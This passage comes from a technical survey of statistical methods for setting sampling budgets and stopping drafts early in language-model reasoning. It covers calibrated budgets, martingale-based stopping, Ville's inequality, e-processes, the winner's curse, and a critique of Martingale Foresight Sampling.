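A calibrated score can still set the budget too low. Suppose the scorer gives 0.3 to a group of problems, half with a pass rate of 0.1 and half with a pass rate of 0.5. The score is calibrated because the average pass rate is 0.3, and the formula gives a budget of 13 samples per problem. With 13 samples, the chance of success is 75% on the harder problems and almost 100% on the easier ones. The average is 87%, well short of the 99% target, because the extra samples on the easier problems don't make up for the shortage on the harder ones.

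Park and colleagues therefore set the budget with the 10th percentile of the plausible pass rates. In this example that is 0.1, so every problem gets 44 samples and the overall chance of success exceeds 99%. They prove that, with no maximum budget and a perfect judge, the chance of success is at least C × (1 − β), where β is the chance that the true pass rate is below the cautious estimate. With C = 0.99 and β = 0.1, this lower bound is 89%. The guarantee holds only if new problems resemble those used for calibration. In practice, even the much less cautious 90th percentile frequently gave reasonably high accuracy with a much smaller budget.

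Ma and colleagues average the chance of success over the whole predicted distribution of pass rates instead of using a single pass rate. In the same example, the smallest n at which the average of 1 − 0.9^n and 1 − 0.5^n reaches 0.99 is 38. This is fewer samples than the 10th percentile requires, and it still meets the target if the predicted distribution is right. In their experiments on MATH, the two strongest generators came close to their best accuracy with about a tenth of the maximum budget. Raw scores again produced nearly the same budget whatever the target.

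BetaPRM, the scorer from Li and colleagues that also predicts how reliable its scores are, can set the budget during sampling. The program writes a few solutions and stops if the top solution's score, minus a margin for uncertainty, is higher than every other solution's score plus its own margin. Otherwise it picks another promising solution, cuts it at a doubtful step and writes new endings. This used up to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions, with no loss of accuracy.

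The rule tests whether the leader is clearly ahead, not whether it is good. If the leader scores 0.3 and every rival 0.1, with small margins of error, the program stops even though a new solution might score 0.9. If two solutions score 0.95, it keeps sampling although either would do. To avoid both problems, a developer needs a threshold on the score itself.

### Dropping drafts below a threshold

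If values are exact and the program drops a draft as soon as its value falls to c or below, at most a share c of the dropped drafts would have passed. Each dropped prefix has at most a share c of completions that would pass, so the same limit holds for the average over those prefixes. In the toy case, a threshold of 0.2 drops the texts that begin with B, and 20% of them would have passed. This is an application of *optional stopping*, the theory of what happens to a martingale when the decision to stop depends on its values so far.

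The threshold can be set to the reward for abandoning the text. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) include such a reward, for example because a person or a stronger model will take over. They prove that stopping whenever the exact value falls below this reward is never worse on average than always finishing. If the reward is 0.3 in the toy case, dropping B raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

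Waiting can be better still if the next token after B will settle whether the text passes, because the program can write that token and use the fallback only if the text has failed. This raises B's value from 0.3 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Davidov and colleagues call this the option value of waiting. Their rule is guaranteed to beat a single check at a fixed position only if low-value drafts can't recover by that position. Their rewards also leave out the compute each token uses, which is the main reason not to wait.

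In the experiments, a small network trained with log loss predicted the final verdict from the generator's internal state at every token. On OlympiadBench, the generator Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When the program abandoned 90% of the texts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. With Qwen2.5 as the generator, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the baselines.

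Language models can also make the forecast themselves. *BAGEN* (2026) stopped agents as soon as they predicted that a task was impossible within their budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had the largest saving but also the highest rate of abandoning runs that would have succeeded, at 6.6%.

### Why repeated checks break the guarantee

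The most obvious danger with learned scores is that they may be systematically too low or too high. If drafts that score 0.2 actually pass half the time, half of the drafts dropped at that score would have passed. Overestimates, which are more common in process reward models, lead to keeping drafts that have little chance of passing.

A program that checks drafts many times can go wrong even if the scores are calibrated at every check. Suppose 400 of 1,000 drafts will fail and the other 600 will pass. At each of five checks, the scorer gives 0.2 to the 400 bad drafts and to 100 of the good ones, choosing a different 100 each time, and gives 1 to the remaining 500. The scores are calibrated at every check because 100 of the 500 drafts scored 0.2 pass, as do all of those scored 1.

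A program that drops drafts with a value estimate of 0.2 removes 500 at the first check, and 20% of them would have passed, matching the estimate. But each of the next four checks removes another 100 drafts, all of which would have passed. After five checks the program has dropped 900 drafts, of which 500, or 56%, would have passed.

The guarantee still holds with inexact values if the score equals the pass rate among drafts with the same score history, because the program's decision uses only that history. The scorer in this example fails that condition because drafts with the history "1, then 0.2" always pass, even though their latest score is 0.2.

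### Limiting the share of good drafts lost

A developer may care more about the share of successful runs that a stopping rule loses than about the share of stopped runs that would have succeeded. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) shows that these two shares can differ widely. Suppose 99% of runs score 0.005 and 1% score 0.5, and each score equals the run's true probability of success. Of 100,000 runs, on average 495 succeed from the low group and 500 from the high group. Stopping every run that scores below 0.01 then loses about half of the successes, although only 0.5% of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

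To limit this loss, they measure how far a run's scores point towards failure. At each step they compute

ratio = probability of these scores among failing runs ÷ probability of these scores among passing runs.

By Bayes' theorem, this equals the current odds against passing divided by the odds at the start. In the toy case, the ratio is 1/4 after A and 4 after B. Among passing texts, 80% begin with A, so their average ratio is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, the same as at the start. The ratio is a martingale among the runs that will pass.

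By *Ville's inequality*, a non-negative martingale starting at 1 then has a chance of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. If the chance were higher, stopping at that level would give an average above 1. So a program that stops a run when the ratio reaches 20 loses at most 5% of the good runs, however often it checks. In the example with 100,000 runs, the odds were already about 100 to 1 against passing, so a score of 0.005 gives a ratio of only 2 and the program would keep those runs.

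The inequality needs exact ratios, which developers don't have. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate them with a simple classifier that predicts the verdict from the history of scores. To choose the threshold, they record the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs, then set a level that few of those runs exceeded. With their settings, a limit of 10% requires at least 49 successful runs.

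The original score can be any number at all, since the classifier turns it into a forecast. In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the limit on lost good runs was 40%:

| Rule | Good runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score, threshold from successful runs | 12% | 36% |
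| Estimated ratio, threshold from successful runs | 31% | 78% |

The full method (last row) stayed within its limit on all six datasets. Recalibrating the scores and using the same fixed threshold did not reliably stay within the limit.

The savings in computation were less impressive. On MATH, the method cut token use by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as much and left accuracy at 48%. At that setting, the method is mainly useful for warning that particular runs are likely to fail.

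The guarantee also holds only as long as new runs resemble the earlier ones. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) has the same limitation. It scores a chain of reasoning by the density of words that express uncertainty, and sets its threshold using the highest scores seen on well-posed questions. This controls how often it wrongly stops on a well-posed question, without treating the score as a probability.

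### Tests without calibration data

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) applies Ville's inequality without using any earlier runs. Its program repeatedly asks the model for its current answer and tracks a signal, such as how long that answer has stayed the same. It then places imaginary bets that the signal is falling, each risking up to half of the current stake, so a fall can multiply the stake by up to 1.5 and a rise can cut it by up to half. The program gives up on the problem when the stake reaches 20 times its starting value. This takes at least nine falls, because the first bet is zero, and has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if falls are no more likely than rises. The program uses a similar series of bets, that the signal is above its recent trend, to decide when to accept the current answer.

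This guarantee doesn't cover whether the accepted answer is correct. If a model increasingly favors a wrong answer, the upward trend in the signal is real, so accepting that answer doesn't count as a false alarm. Lee and colleagues state this limit and test accuracy separately. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, using at most half the tokens, their method averaged 57.4% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for the best rival that used 50 calibration runs. When the program could accept answers early but not give up, the gap narrowed, with 56.7% against 54.5%. Running every problem to the end gave 72.6%.

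### What selection does to a score

After a program picks the highest-scoring draft, a developer may want to reuse that draft's score, for instance to decide whether to show the answer to a user. If each score is the exact value of its prefix, the chosen draft's score is still right after selection. This is because the choice was based only on prefixes and scores, which give no further information about how that draft will end.

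Scores that are right only on average can fail this test badly. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the scorer gives each draft either a high or a low score:

| Prompts | Drafts with a high score | Pass rate of those drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 90% |
| Hard | 10% | 10% |

High-scoring drafts pass 90% of the time on easy prompts and 10% of the time on hard ones. Nine in ten of them come from easy prompts, so their pass rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The scorer is calibrated if it gives these drafts 0.82 and gives 0.1 to low-scoring drafts, which pass 10% of the time. Suppose the program then writes 64 drafts for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Almost every prompt has at least one draft that scores 0.82. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, the winners come equally from both groups, and only 50% of them pass.

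Random errors in the scores have a similar effect, known as the *winner's curse* or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives its size. If true values and noise each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts appears to be 0.25 above the average but is really only 0.125 above it. Thresholds have the same problem. With the same noise, a draft whose true value is 0.1 below the threshold will clear it 16% of the time, and when it does, its score is too high by 0.15 on average.

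Even so, the choice itself may still be right. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomised experiments, notes that the loss from a bad choice depends only on which option one picks, not on its estimated value. But a developer who needs to know the winner's chance of passing should estimate it again, using either new rollouts from the winning draft or a calibration set of earlier winners.

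### Martingale Foresight Sampling

*Martingale Foresight Sampling* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses martingale theory to make all of these decisions at once. The method keeps eight drafts and samples eight short continuations for each possible next step. A step's value is how much it raises the foresight probability, which is the probability the generator assigns to its own continuation. The method drops drafts that fall too far behind the best one. When no step would raise the foresight probability meaningfully, it stops looking ahead, finishes the surviving drafts and takes a majority vote.

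With Llama 3.1 8B, the method averaged 60.2% on six sets of reasoning problems. The strongest earlier method, φ-Decoding, averaged 59.5%, and a single ordinary answer averaged 44.9%. The method used about a third less computation than φ-Decoding but 33 times as much as the single answer. Because it ends with a vote, a natural comparison is a vote among 33 independent answers, but the main results don't include one. The ablations suggest that the stopping rule helps. Without it, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 87.6% to 85.8% and computation rose by more than half.

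The theorems support these rules less than the paper suggests. To value steps, Li and colleagues cite Doob's decomposition, which splits a process into a predictable trend and an unpredictable remainder. The decomposition applies to almost any process, including the generator's confidence, but the trend then describes confidence rather than the chance of passing. For example, a generator that always makes the same mistake after some prefix gives that continuation a probability of 1, although its chance of passing is 0.

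They look for drafts whose score is expected to rise, but the probability of the remaining text tends to rise anyway as less of it remains. If each of the last ten tokens has a probability of 0.9, their joint probability is 0.35. Five tokens later, the joint probability of the remaining five is 0.59, whether or not the answer is right. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that average confidence increased even in runs that ended with a wrong answer.

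Li and colleagues' own measurements, which use the logarithms of token probabilities, don't show the predicted rise. The average trend was negative on both correct paths (−0.458) and incorrect ones (−1.027), though the difference may well help to rank drafts.

The stopping rule relies on a theorem that a bounded martingale eventually converges. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, so one step without a change in the score is weak evidence that the score has converged. If the toy generator wrote its filler token before choosing A or B, even exact values would stay at 0.5 during the filler, and the program would stop looking ahead just before the only choice that matters.

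The paper supports its rule for dropping drafts with an inequality that limits how high a process is likely to climb, but the rule needs a limit on how often a draft that has fallen behind catches up. The published formula also doesn't match the results. It sets the permitted gap at the average score plus λ standard deviations, so a larger λ should drop fewer drafts and use more computation. In the experiments, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.8 instead cut computation by a fifth on one set of problems and by a third on another.

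Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the foresight probability. If the method used exact pass probabilities instead, Ville's inequality would supply the missing limit. A draft with a value of 0.1 would have at most a one-in-eight chance of ever reaching 0.8 if the base generator continued it.
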